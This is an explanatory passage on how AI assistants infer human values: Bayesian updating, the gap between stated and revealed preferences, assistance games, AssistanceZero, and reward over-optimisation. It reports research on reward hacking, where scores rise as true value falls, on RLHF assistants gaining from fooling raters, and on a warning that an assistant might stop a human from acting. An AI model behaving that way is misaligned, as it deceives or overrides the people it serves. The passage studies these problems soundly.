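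The researchers assigned about 40 people to each version of the system. Participants answered questions for five minutes and then chose between two *New York Times* articles 15 times. Systems scored higher if their predictions of these choices improved quickly. Given the same questions and answers, the Bayesian model predicted the choices better than GPT-4 did from the transcript. The Bayesian model also predicted better from answers to its own questions than from answers to comparisons that GPT-4 had chosen.

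However, when GPT-4 made the predictions, open-ended questions worked far better than comparisons, whichever system had chosen the comparisons. The open-ended version followed *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), which prompts a language model to interview the user. Careful statistics can make better use of each comparison, but people answering in their own words can also mention things that are not among the ten features.

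Some preferences don't fit a list of weights. A traveller might want the cheapest flight when they're paying and the fastest when their employer is. *GUIDE* (2026), which adapts OPEN to choosing investments, keeps the particle filter for preferences such as risk tolerance and adds a separate symbolic layer for conditional rules. That layer could also hold an unconditional rule, such as never flying over a war zone.

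### Hypotheses written in language

A system can also write each hypothesis as a sentence, such as "prefers short flights unless the fare is more than double". *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026) uses a language model's output as the prior, so hypotheses that the model proposes more often start with a higher probability. The model then makes predictions under each hypothesis, and the method gives more weight to hypotheses whose predictions match the data. Disagreement among the remaining hypotheses indicates how much uncertainty remains.

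*HyperTrace* (2026) applies a similar idea to one user's conversation. The system keeps five weighted descriptions of what the user currently wants, such as concise implementation details or more cautious wording, and a language model scores candidate replies under each. After feedback, the system revises and reweights the descriptions and drops those with little support. It also introduces different kinds of preference, because otherwise the five descriptions can easily become versions of the same early guess.

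In these systems, a language model supplies part of the model of the person. *APRICOT* (2024), a planning system for robots, prompts a language model to role-play a user with each candidate preference and estimates how likely that user would be to answer yes or no. It uses these probabilities to choose its next question by expected information gain. If the language model's predicted answers reflect a stereotype, the system may reach the wrong conclusion even though its calculation is correct.

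*Where and What* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning in a shopping assistant. For each item in a shop, a language model estimates how likely the user's remark would be if they wanted the item and if they didn't. "Any other options?" is more likely from someone who doesn't want the item on offer. On one benchmark, the assistant's top recommendation was the right item 38.8% of the time with this step and 31.9% without it. On another, the figures were 39.4% and 34.0%. The model compares only two hypotheses per item, so even a crude belief seems to be useful.

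### Networks that learn to update

A network can also learn to do the updating. *VISTA* trains an encoder that takes survey answers and outputs a mean and a range for the user's values, much as the personalised reward models described earlier do. Updating on each new answer takes only one pass through the network.

The belief can be even less explicit. A recurrent network reads evidence one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, called its state, from each item to the next. Suppose a designer trains one to predict the next booking of many simulated travellers, half of whom have d = 2 and half d = −1. After B, B, B and A, the prediction that minimises the average loss is a 79% chance of B, the same as the Bayesian forecast. The network can match that forecast after every possible history only if its state contains the information in the posterior, even though the designer never programmed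 in the hypotheses or Bayes' rule.

*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* uses this reasoning to explain how language models learn from examples in a prompt. A Bayesian predictor adapts faster on average than any other to tasks drawn from its training mix, so training a model to predict well should produce something close to a Bayesian predictor. But *Everything Is Prediction*, a review of machine learning as Bayesian inference, cautions that language models only partially pass tests of whether they behave this way. For instance, their predictions can change when the same examples appear in a different order, whereas the order of the traveller's bookings did not affect the 0.85.

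### Do language models revise their beliefs correctly?

The easiest way to give a language model evidence about a user is to keep the whole conversation in its prompt. *BED-LLM* (2025) found that a model prompted this way often expresses beliefs that conflict with the user's earlier answers.

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) used a flight-booking task, adapted from *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), to measure the problem. In each of five rounds, a language model recommended one of three flights and then learned which one a simulated user preferred. The flights varied in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. There were 624 possible users, each with a different combination of preferences. After every round, the researchers tested the model on 100 new sets of flights. They compared it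 with a "Bayesian Assistant", which started by treating all 624 users as equally likely and updated those probabilities exactly by Bayes' rule.

The Bayesian Assistant's accuracy rose from 58% after the first round to 81% after the fifth, where guessing would give 33%. The best language model, Llama 3 70B, reached 58%. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45% to 51% and GPT-4.1 Mini from 40% to 42%, while Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model, stayed at 37%. People who took the assistant's role improved from 39% to 47%, so the task isn't easy for people either. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

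Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models in two ways. One version learned to imitate an oracle that always recommended the flight the user wanted. The other learned to imitate the Bayesian Assistant, including its mistakes. They tested both versions on flights and on two tasks that were not in the training data. The results for Gemma were:

| Training | Flights, after round 1 | Flights, after round 5 | Hotels, final round | Web shopping, final round |
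|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| Correct answers | 50% | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| Bayesian guesses | 57% | 76% | 66% | 73% |

Imitating the Bayesian guesses, which are sometimes wrong, also worked better for Llama and Qwen than imitating answers that are always correct, although for Qwen the advantage in web shopping was only three points. The correct answer in the first round depends on preferences the model cannot yet infer, while the Bayesian guess depends only on the evidence so far. The researchers hypothesised that imitating such guesses teaches a model to stay uncertain and to update.

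The advantage was less clear with real people. When 500 participants stated their preferences and then chose flights, every system did worse than with simulated users, because participants' choices didn't always match their stated preferences. The untrained models did well from the start, probably because most people prefer cheap flights, but they didn't improve with more evidence. The models with Bayesian training did improve, and outperformed the Bayesian Assistant. The Assistant evaluated each hypothesis by whether it was compatible with the user's choice, so an inconsistent choice could badly skew its estimates. The trained models only approximated this calculation, and inconsistent choices affected them less.

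Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined what the two kinds of training changed inside Gemma. The version trained on Bayesian guesses made the same recommendation as the Bayesian Assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers. The researchers could read approximate beliefs about the user from the middle layers of both networks, using simple statistical models called probes. To check whether the networks used these beliefs, the researchers blended in internal activity typical of users with a different preference. The Bayesian version then correctly changed or kept its recommendation 77% of the time, compared with 52% for the other version, which is close to chance.

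They also used an explicit formula to calculate the best recommendation from the beliefs they had read from each network. This raised agreement with the Bayesian Assistant from 84% to 86% for the Bayesian version and from 69% to 78% for the network trained on correct answers. The second network therefore contained information about the user that its own recommendations did not use.

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in seven models without Bayesian training. Each model saw 50 film ratings from a user who belonged to one of four types, then had to identify the type and predict the user's rating of another film. The study measured the distance between the model's probabilities and the exact Bayesian ones on a scale from 0 to 100. From the smallest Llama model to the largest, the distance fell from 61 to 45 for the user's type but rose from 28 to 53 for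 the rating. Some distance was inevitable because the models saw only each type's average ratings, while the exact calculation used the full distributions, but this doesn't explain why the larger model did better on the first task and worse on the second.

Language models may revise their beliefs less accurately as an interaction gets longer. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared language models' belief updates with the correct Bayesian updates in games with hidden information. The models' updates were fairly close to the correct ones at first but became less so as the games went on. An assistant that serves someone for months would need some protection against this, such as keeping its beliefs in a separate record.

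There is some evidence that an explicit record helps. When Qiu and colleagues asked a model to rate the user's preferences from 1 to 5 and calculated the recommendation from those ratings, the results were generally better than when the model recommended directly. But this requires a formula that turns preferences into choices. They had one for flights with four features, but web shopping involved too many possible preferences to specify, so they couldn't build a Bayesian Assistant to compare the models with. Most of the models tested were small or date from 2024 and early 2025, and Qiu and colleagues leave open whether Bayesian training would help larger models or ones trained to reason in words.

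## What do statements reveal that choices do not, and the reverse?

So far the assistant has learned only from what the traveller books. Travellers also give instructions, rate their trips, change itineraries and say things like "I try to save money". Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that a system can learn from all of these in the same way, by treating each one as a choice among things the person could have done.

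### Treating everything as a choice

To interpret a piece of behaviour this way, the system needs a choice set and a grounding. The choice set, C, contains the options the person had, including ones nobody spelled out. The grounding, ψ, translates each option into the outcome it stands for, because a reward function can score a flight but not a sentence or the press of a button. If the person's reward function is r, the probability that they do c is

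P(c | r, C) = e^(β × r(ψ(c))) / (the sum of e^(β × r(ψ(c′))) over every option c′ in C)

If an option could stand for several outcomes, the formula uses their average score. When the options are just two flights, the formula reduces to the logistic choice rule.

Suppose the assistant is about to buy cheap flight A and the traveller presses "cancel". The traveller could also have done nothing, so C contains cancelling, which stands for taking no flight, and doing nothing, which stands for taking flight A. Let no flight score 0, and let A score 1 if price matters most to the traveller and −1 if time does. With β = 1, the probability of cancelling is 0.27 if price matters most and 0.73 if time does. A system that started with even odds would now be 73% confident that time matters most. Jeon and colleagues apply the same reasoning when someone switches off a robot. The robot should infer that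 the person preferred stopping it to whatever it was about to do.

Even the state of an empty room can be evidence of what people want. In another of the paper's examples, a robot can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet that has no footprints on it. Here C is the set of states the room could have been in, and each state stands for the past behaviour that would have led to it. Suppose people have crossed the room ten times since the carpet was last cleaned. If they had picked one of the two routes at random each time, the chance of finding no footprints would be 1 in 1,024. They were probably avoiding the carpet, so the robot should avoid it too.

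Other kinds of evidence fit the same pattern.

| What the person does | What they could have done instead | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two results | Pick the other | The chosen result |
| Demonstrates a task | Do it any other way | The behaviour they demonstrated |
| Edits a result | Leave it alone | The edited version |
| Gives an instruction | Give any other instruction the system understands | The average of all behaviour that follows the instruction |
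| Praises the system | Criticise it | What the system did |
| Criticises the system | Praise it | What the person had expected |
| Writes a scoring rule | Write a different rule | The behaviour the rule produces in the situations it was written for |

The entries for praise and criticism reflect a finding that people judge performance against their expectations, so a low rating may come from someone who had a decent trip but expected a better one. The last row suggests treating a stated principle as good evidence about ordinary cases but weak evidence about unusual ones. Someone who says "always take the cheapest flight" probably has ordinary trips in mind, so the principle is weak evidence about a fare with a 19-hour layover.

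This approach can lead to badly wrong conclusions about a person's values if the system is mistaken about which options the person had, which Jeon and colleagues call a major concern. For example, the carpet may be spotless because nobody has entered the room, and the traveller may have booked the short flight, B, because A had sold out.

The kind of feedback a person gives is also a choice. If the traveller could have asked for a shorter flight but cancelled instead, they may not want to fly at all. In one simulation, a robot had to reach a goal without crossing lava, and a person could either correct its path or switch it off. When every available correction led through lava, switching it off was usually the better choice. A robot that was switched off and considered the corrections the person could have made became more confident that lava was bad. When the person corrected the robot instead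 of switching it off, it learned that reaching the goal was important. Robots that reasoned this way performed better in new layouts if the simulated person was good at choosing between the two kinds of feedback. Whether real people choose well enough for this to help is an open question.

### What one sentence adds

After three bookings of B and one of A, the assistant's belief that time matters most to the traveller was 0.85, or odds of about 5.7 to 1. The traveller now says, "I try to save money." Suppose people who care most about price are three times as likely to say this as people who care most about time. The statement then divides the odds by three, to about 1.9 to 1, so the belief falls to about 0.66.

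The result depends heavily on the assumed factor of three. If the system treated the sentence as a choice of A over B, it would count as much as another booking of A, which is about six times as likely if price matters, and the belief would fall to 0.48. Jeon and colleagues allow each kind of feedback to have its own β, so a designer can give statements less weight by lowering their β. A value of about 0.64 gives the factor of three. If nearly everyone claims to be careful with money, the right factor is close to one and the sentence should hardly change the belief.

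A statement should therefore outweigh a choice when people with different values are more likely to make the same choice than the same statement. If A had sold out before all three bookings of B, those bookings are no evidence of the traveller's preferences about time and price, so even a casual remark is better evidence. Statements that don't flatter the speaker also deserve more weight than statements that do. Statements can also cover situations that haven't come up yet. A traveller can say that they refuse to fly over a war zone, but their bookings would show this only if they had turned down such a flight when it was otherwise the better option. If the traveller says they've just lost their job, last year's bookings may no longer be a good guide.

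Choices are better evidence of trade-offs than statements are. A series of bookings at known fares can narrow down how much an hour is worth to someone, which can't be inferred from a statement like "I try to save money." Most people would struggle to state that number.

The system also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the traveller says "I try to save money" five times and the system divides the odds by three each time, its belief that time matters falls to about 2%. But someone who has said it once is likely to say it again, whatever their values. Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent given the person's values. Bookings made out of habit aren't independent either.

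Someone can sincerely try to save money and still book the short flight three times in four. The calculation treats the statement and the bookings as conflicting evidence about a single fact, but the bookings may show what the traveller tends to do while the statement describes what they would like to do. No choice of factor resolves this difficulty, and the assistant then has to decide which of the two to help with.

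### Are choices more honest than words?

Economists have traditionally given choices priority over statements. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, mention two reasons: statements may not predict behaviour, and people's answers may be affected by things other than their preferences, such as what they think a researcher wants to hear. Choices also have consequences for the person making them. People have to pay for the flights they book, but they can claim to be thrifty without spending any less. When participants in Qiu and colleagues' experiment chose flights that conflicted with their stated preferences, someone who trusts choices would discount the statements.

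The argument for following what people say is that their behaviour includes lapses they regret. Values are partly aspirations, so people can hold a value they fail to live up to. If someone who has given up smoking accepts a cigarette at a party, it would be a mistake to conclude that they want to take up smoking again. An assistant that gave people what their behaviour suggests they want could strengthen habits they are trying to control.

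In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert cites the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1984 that people have preferences about their own preferences. For example, a former smoker at a party may want a cigarette and also want not to want one. If they smoke, their choice shows the craving but not the wish to be free of it. Lambert concludes, pessimistically, that preferences may be impossible to measure.

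Neither statements nor choices are always the better guide to a person's values. People's descriptions of their values can be vague or flattering, and a traveller who says they want to save money but keeps paying more for shorter flights may be happy with those flights. The better guide is whichever the person would side with after thinking it over. That can differ from one decision to the next, and an assistant that sees only the booking often can't tell which it is.

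### When longer visits make people worse off

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate the problem with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who concludes that the guest loves chips will refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone takes it away. The paper models a person using an online platform as having an impulsive side and a planning side. It assumes, without proving, that the planning side's preferences are the person's real ones.

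The user views one item after another. Each is worth v on average while the planning side is interested, and takes time that is worth W elsewhere. After each item, the planning side stays interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it, but the impulsive side still moves on to the next item with probability p. The expected value and length of a visit are

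value = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

items viewed = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the visit that the user wants, and the second covers the items they view when they would rather stop. If the expected value is negative, they don't visit. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, making the content more compulsive has the following effect.

| p | Items viewed | Value to the user |
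|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (doesn't visit) | 0 |

If a platform measures only how long visits last, that measure will improve steadily until the user suddenly quits. The researchers proved that, when the platform can vary only p, the setting that maximises visit length leaves the user with zero value. This also holds in an example where more compulsive content is more enjoyable, although a moderate p can then be best for the user.

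Longer visits can also be a good sign. If p stays at 0 and the platform raises q to 0.9 by offering content that holds the user's interest for longer, the user again views ten items, but the visit is now worth 10. This visit is as long as the one that was worth nothing, so the platform needs other evidence to tell them apart. Kleinberg and colleagues assume throughout that the platform wants its users to be happy. The platform fails them because its human model is wrong, and a platform that also profits from longer visits would have less reason to correct the mistake.

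### What people click on and what they say they want

The model shows that engagement and people's considered preferences can diverge, but not how often they do. To measure the gap, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets in the feed that Twitter ranked by predicted engagement, such as likes, replies and time spent on a tweet. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

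Participants rated the tweets from the ranked feed slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Tweets in the ranked feed were also angrier (by 0.47 standard deviations), and its political tweets left people feeling worse about the other side (by 0.17). Twitter's own experiments had found that this kind of ranking increased the time people spent on the platform. Engagement therefore predicted what people said they wanted passably in general, but poorly for politics.

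The researchers then simulated a feed based on people's stated preferences, using the ten tweets each participant had rated highest out of the roughly 20 collected. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the participant's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The 20 tweets may have included few civil ones from political opponents, so a larger pool might give a better result. Still, following what people say they want can make their feed more one-sided.

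Platforms already use some statements, such as answers to "How interested are you in this post?" Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven content-ranking platforms agreed that using such answers can make people more likely to keep using a service. But platforms collect far fewer survey answers than clicks, so engagement remains the main influence on what people see.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examines broad values instead of opinions about individual posts. In autumn 2024, the researchers recruited 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter). They used a language model to label the posts in the users' feeds for 19 values from a standard psychological theory, including tradition, caring and concern for nature. They then compared these with the values participants said they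 held, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when they are opposite. The average correlation was 0.30 for posts from accounts people followed, but −0.15 for the values the feed's algorithm tended to promote. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

People's own engagement suggests a possible explanation. These are the average correlations between participants' stated values and the posts they engaged with:

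| Type of engagement | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Likes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replies | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People's choices to follow an account, like a post or repost it fit their stated values reasonably well, but their replies don't, perhaps because people often reply to argue. Code that the company published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. In Jeon and colleagues' terms, the platform may have the wrong grounding, because it treats a reply as a request for more of the same when the person may be objecting to the post. Epstein and colleagues suggest this could create a loop in which arguing with posts brings more posts to argue with. They haven't tested this causally, and their data on personal engagement came from only 149 people, with replies making up 6.8% of it.

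These results suggest that actions are not always a better guide to people's values than words. Some actions, such as deciding whom to follow, seem to reflect values much better than others, so a system that learns from behaviour should not treat every click as equally good evidence of what a person values.

### Asking people in conversation

A single statement is often too vague to act on. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* gives the example of someone who says they enjoy articles about tennis. They might follow the professional circuit or want to improve their own serve, and it isn't clear whether they'd enjoy a tennis-themed satire. The study tested whether a language model could resolve such ambiguities by asking questions.

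The researchers recruited 388 people and divided them between three topics: which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what counts as a valid email address. In some groups, GPT-4 interviewed people for five minutes using made-up cases for them to judge, yes-or-no questions or open-ended questions, depending on the group. In other groups, people wrote a paragraph about their preferences without help. For the article topic, two more groups labelled existing articles, which the system picked either at random or to cover a variety of subjects.

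Everyone then judged a new set of cases, and GPT-4 predicted their answers from what they had said or labelled. The score depended on how much probability GPT-4 gave to people's actual answers and how quickly that probability rose during the five minutes. The interviews often led to better predictions than the other methods. People found the interviews no more effort and said the questions raised considerations they hadn't thought of. GPT-4 made the predictions in every group, so the improvement must have come from the information people gave.

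A conversation can also help people work out what they think. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that shows a person a few varied examples of an AI agent's behaviour and collects their comments. A language model, GPT-3.5, then infers which features the person may be using to judge the agent, and suggests others to consider. The person responds, and can go through the examples again if they have changed their mind. They then judge the example about which the system is most uncertain. Finally, the language model uses the whole conversation to predict how the person would judge new behaviour, so it serves as a reward model for that individual.

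In the first study, 21 participants taught the system what they meant by "respectful" behaviour in a simple game where agents collect apples from orchards, some of which belong to other agents. In the second, nine participants taught it how a self-driving car should act when every option would harm someone. The researchers compared the system with a similar one that collected comments on examples but left out the reflective dialogue, and with small neural networks trained on 30 labelled examples from each person. Some networks learned from one participant's labels, and others from everyone's. The figures below are for the simplest type of network.

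| Method | Respectful behaviour | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Comments without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Network for each person | 59% | 79% |
| One network for everyone | 48% | 77% |

The accuracy measure for the first study gives equal weight to respectful and disrespectful behaviour, so guessing would score 50%. The pooled network did no better, because people had very different ideas of respect. One participant cared only about whether the agent stayed in its own part of the orchard, while three others each considered seven features. People agreed more about the self-driving car, and there the networks clearly beat the dialogue.

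Reflection improved accuracy in both studies, but the second had so few participants that its true improvement, measured at 12 points, could plausibly be anything from 4 to 27. The dialogue needed only four to six examples per person, which Blair and colleagues consider an advantage, but it took longer than labelling. Participants in the car study spent about 18 minutes on the dialogue and 12 minutes labelling 50 scenarios, so the 30 labels that trained the more accurate network would have taken them about seven minutes.

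It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from understanding people better. Participants labelled the test examples after the dialogue, and several said the system's suggestions had changed their definition of respect. If they then used features the system had suggested, its predictions would have become more accurate partly because it had influenced their labels.

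## How does acting on beliefs about values differ from optimising a reward model?

Reward models and belief-based value models can start from the same evidence, such as a person's choices and remarks, and the same model of human behaviour. They can also do part of the same calculation.

### What the two approaches share

The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, so minimising it finds the scores that make people's choices most probable. A penalty on large scores plays the part of a prior. Half the sum of the squared scores, for instance, is the negative logarithm of a standard bell curve centred on zero, apart from a constant. Minimising the loss plus this penalty therefore finds the scores with the highest posterior probability. In other words, a reward model trained with such a penalty is the single most probable hypothesis in a Bayesian posterior. (When a neural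 network produces the scores, designers usually penalise its weights instead, and the same argument applies to the weights.)

For the traveller who booked short flight B four times out of four, this penalty gave a d of about 1.5. The posterior of a Bayesian system with the matching prior also peaks at 1.5. The reward model keeps only that estimate, while the Bayesian system keeps the whole distribution, including a 4% chance that d is negative and the traveller prefers A.

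### When the best guess and the average disagree

Whether the lost information matters depends on the decision. The traveller's four bookings, three of B and one of A, left the system 85% confident that time matters most to them and 15% confident that price does. They already hold a ticket for A. The assistant can keep it, change it to B, or change it to E, an express flight that is even faster than B but extremely expensive. The scores below are relative to keeping A.

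| Action | Score if time matters | Score if price matters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change to B | 2 | −1 | 1.55 |
| Change to E | 3 | −8 | 1.35 |
| Ask, then do what suits them | 3 | 0 | 2.55, minus the cost of asking |

An assistant that acts on its best guess changes the ticket to E, because it thinks time probably matters most to the traveller. One that averages over its beliefs chooses B, because a 15% chance of a very unwelcome bill outweighs the extra speed. Averaging assumes that a point of score means the same under both hypotheses. Asking the traveller is better than either choice if the interruption lowers the traveller's score by less than one point.

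Rohin Shah and colleagues distinguished the two approaches in 2020. In reward learning, the system finishes learning the score before optimising it, whereas in assistance a single policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, both learns and acts. An assistant that had to commit now would do best by choosing B, in line with Ramachandran and Amir's result about acting on the mean reward function. Asking is worthwhile only if the assistant's later actions can depend on the answer.

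The same reasoning can favour waiting. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies an assistant that learns nothing about the person's reward function until some later time, when it learns the full function. Until then, the best policy trades off expected reward against the ability to do well under many possible reward functions. For example, if the traveller is in the air until this evening, the assistant could give up 0.2 points for an option to change to E tonight. The option leaves both A and E available, so it is worth 2.35 on average, more than committing to any of the three flights.

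A reward model will score clarifying questions highly if people preferred them in the training comparisons. But Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *AssistanceZero* that RLHF usually trains an assistant to produce single responses that people rate highly, which discourages it from asking or hedging. An assistant that does ask a question will do so because questions have scored well in general, without working out whether the answer to this particular one could change its decision.

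### Assistance games, formally

An assistance game, in which a human and an assistant share one reward function, specifies:

- a set of states, s, and a set of actions for each player, a^H for the human and a^R for the assistant
- a set of possible reward parameters, θ, which describe what the human wants
- a probability distribution from which the game draws the first state and θ
- a rule giving the probability of each next state after the players act
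- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

Only the human sees θ. At each step t, both players act and both receive the reward R(s, a^H, a^R; θ). Together they try to maximise

J = the expected value of the sum, over all steps t, of γ^(t−1) × R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; θ)

The human chooses actions based on the state and θ, while the assistant must choose based on the history of states and actions. In the flight example, θ represents whether time or price matters most, and the traveller's bookings give information about it. Reward modelling resembles a restricted version of this game in which the human makes all their comparisons first and the assistant then acts without learning anything more.

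An assistant in this game gains nothing by fooling the human, because its reward depends on θ and not on the human's opinion of the result. Under RLHF, an answer that fools its raters scores as well as one that deserves its rating. But the game's advantage is only guaranteed in the mathematics. Training a real assistant this way requires some way to calculate R, and an error in that calculation can again reward the assistant for fooling the human.

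If the human's policy is fixed, finding the best assistant becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the decision-maker can't see everything that matters. The problem is harder when the human and the assistant adapt to each other. In *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) shows that the pair can be much more efficient when the human deliberately teaches than when the assistant learns by imitation. In one of his settings, the human doesn't yet know which of several options is best and uses their actions purely as a code to tell the assistant what they have found out. The pair can then learn as fast as possible, but if the assistant decodes the actions differently from how the human encoded them, the results can be arbitrarily bad.

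Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study how two players could develop a shared code through repeated play. The human sees the true situation each round, and the assistant sees only what the human does. They give the first efficient learning algorithms with a guarantee. Over many rounds, the pair earns on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction, under the usual assumptions about which problems are hard. This limit applies to the worst case, so an assistant could still do far better on a particular task.

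### AssistanceZero

Earlier experiments with assistance games mostly involved about ten possible goals or fewer, on small two-dimensional grids. Laidlaw and colleagues built a harder test based on the video game Minecraft. A human player builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant cannot see. The world is a grid of 1,100 cells, each containing one of ten block types (including air), and there are over 10^400 possible goals. The human and the assistant both gain a point when either of them places or removes a block correctly, and both lose a point for a mistake. The assistant can help dig out the foundations with little knowledge of the goal, but it needs to know a lot to add the final decorations.

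The researchers first trained the assistant with a simulated human, using PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. It learned to do almost nothing. Most of its early guesses about where blocks belonged were wrong and lost points, and its reward also depended on the human's moves, which made it hard to tell which of its own moves had helped.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network uses the game's history to estimate the probability of each type of block at each location in the finished house and to predict the human's next action. A search algorithm adapted from AlphaZero, the chess and Go program, then uses these predictions to simulate what might follow from each possible move. The researchers tested both assistants over 1,000 episodes on houses that weren't in the training data.

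| Assistant | Human's building actions | Goal completed | Goal built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 70.8% | – |
| PPO with memory | 203 | 71.6% | 0.0% |
| AssistanceZero | 158 | 79.8% | 27.0% |

The best PPO variant built 7.2% of the goal. It had no memory, got extra training in placing the right blocks, and earned reward only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this way of assigning reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to stop the human from acting so it could do the work itself.

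The assistant also needs a model of the human, and the logistic rule did badly in this role. The researchers compared eight models with recordings of five people building houses. One of them approximated the logistic rule by training a simulated player to maximise reward with some randomness. It predicted people's actions worse than any other model, and it finished 96% of a house in five minutes, while real players finished 42%. Models that only imitated the recordings predicted actions much better but built too slowly. A model that combined imitation with planning predicted actions nearly as well and finished 44% in five minutes. With this more realistic simulated human, AssistanceZero reduced the number of actions the human took from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert, as in the first stage of RLHF, reduced it only to 241.

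The researchers then tested the assistants with real people. Each participant built the same house once for practice, then four more times in random order: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that when they removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero would often remove the rest.

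This is good evidence that an assistant can act on uncertain beliefs about a very large number of goals. It is weaker evidence about values, because the participants were given a goal and knew exactly what it was from the blueprint on their screens. Laidlaw and colleagues also left full RLHF out of the comparison, partly because a rater would struggle to say whether stepping left was more helpful than stepping up.

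### How optimising a score goes wrong

In a 2023 study, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured over-optimisation, in which an assistant's score keeps rising while its results get worse. They used one reward model, called the "gold" model, as a stand-in for people's true preferences, and trained other reward models to imitate it. As they optimised an assistant against one of the imitations, its gold score rose at first and then fell.

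Suppose, for example, that 1% of the itineraries an assistant might suggest include a connection too short to make. Nobody compared such itineraries during training, and the reward model scores them 2, although their true value is −2. Half of the rest are good, worth 1, and half are mediocre, worth 0, and the reward model scores all of these correctly. As before, k is the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

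| Penalty k | Impossible connections | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 4% | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 1.01 | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 52% | 1.51 | −0.57 |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 2.00 | −1.99 |

Mild training helps because it favours good itineraries over mediocre ones. Stronger training increasingly favours itineraries that score well because of the mistake, and the score alone doesn't show that this is happening.

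Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive an exact expression for the value lost in this way. Because the best assistant weights answers by e^(score/k), an error in the score multiplies an answer's weight by e^(error/k). For the impossible connections, which have an error of 4, that factor is about 55 when k is 1 and nearly 9 million when k is 0.25. Monteiro Paes and colleagues add that the errors can grow without limit even if training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss perfectly, because comparisons show which answer people prefer but not by how much. They suggest also asking people how strong their preferences are.

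Some errors come from what the score leaves out. Hadfield-Menell proves that, under fairly general conditions, optimising any fixed score that omits something a person cares about eventually does unlimited harm. This happens because what the score includes and what it omits compete for the same resources. For example, an assistant that scores itineraries only on price and journey time will keep shortening connections, because its score leaves out the risk of missing one. He proposes continually updating the score while the system is in use and limiting how much the system changes the world.

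### Using uncertainty to limit the damage

A system could avoid relying on unreliable scores if it could identify them. One way to do this is to train several reward models, known as an ensemble, and see where their scores differ. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same comparisons with the same settings, and the models' scores for a simple factual answer about who created Superman still varied widely.

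Banerjee and colleagues use this disagreement to adjust the penalty. Instead of applying the same k to every answer, they multiply the penalty by the variance of the answer's score, so the assistant drifts less towards answers the ensemble disagrees about. Suppose the variance is 1 for ordinary itineraries and 4 for those with impossible connections. With k at 0.25, itineraries with impossible connections would make up 1.5% of suggestions instead of 52%, and the average true value would be 0.94 instead of −0.57. In the paper's own example, which has three possible answers, training on noisy scores left the assistant worse than it had started 39% of the time. Accounting for the variance reduced this to 0.15%. However, a cautious assistant gains less when the scores happen to be accurate.

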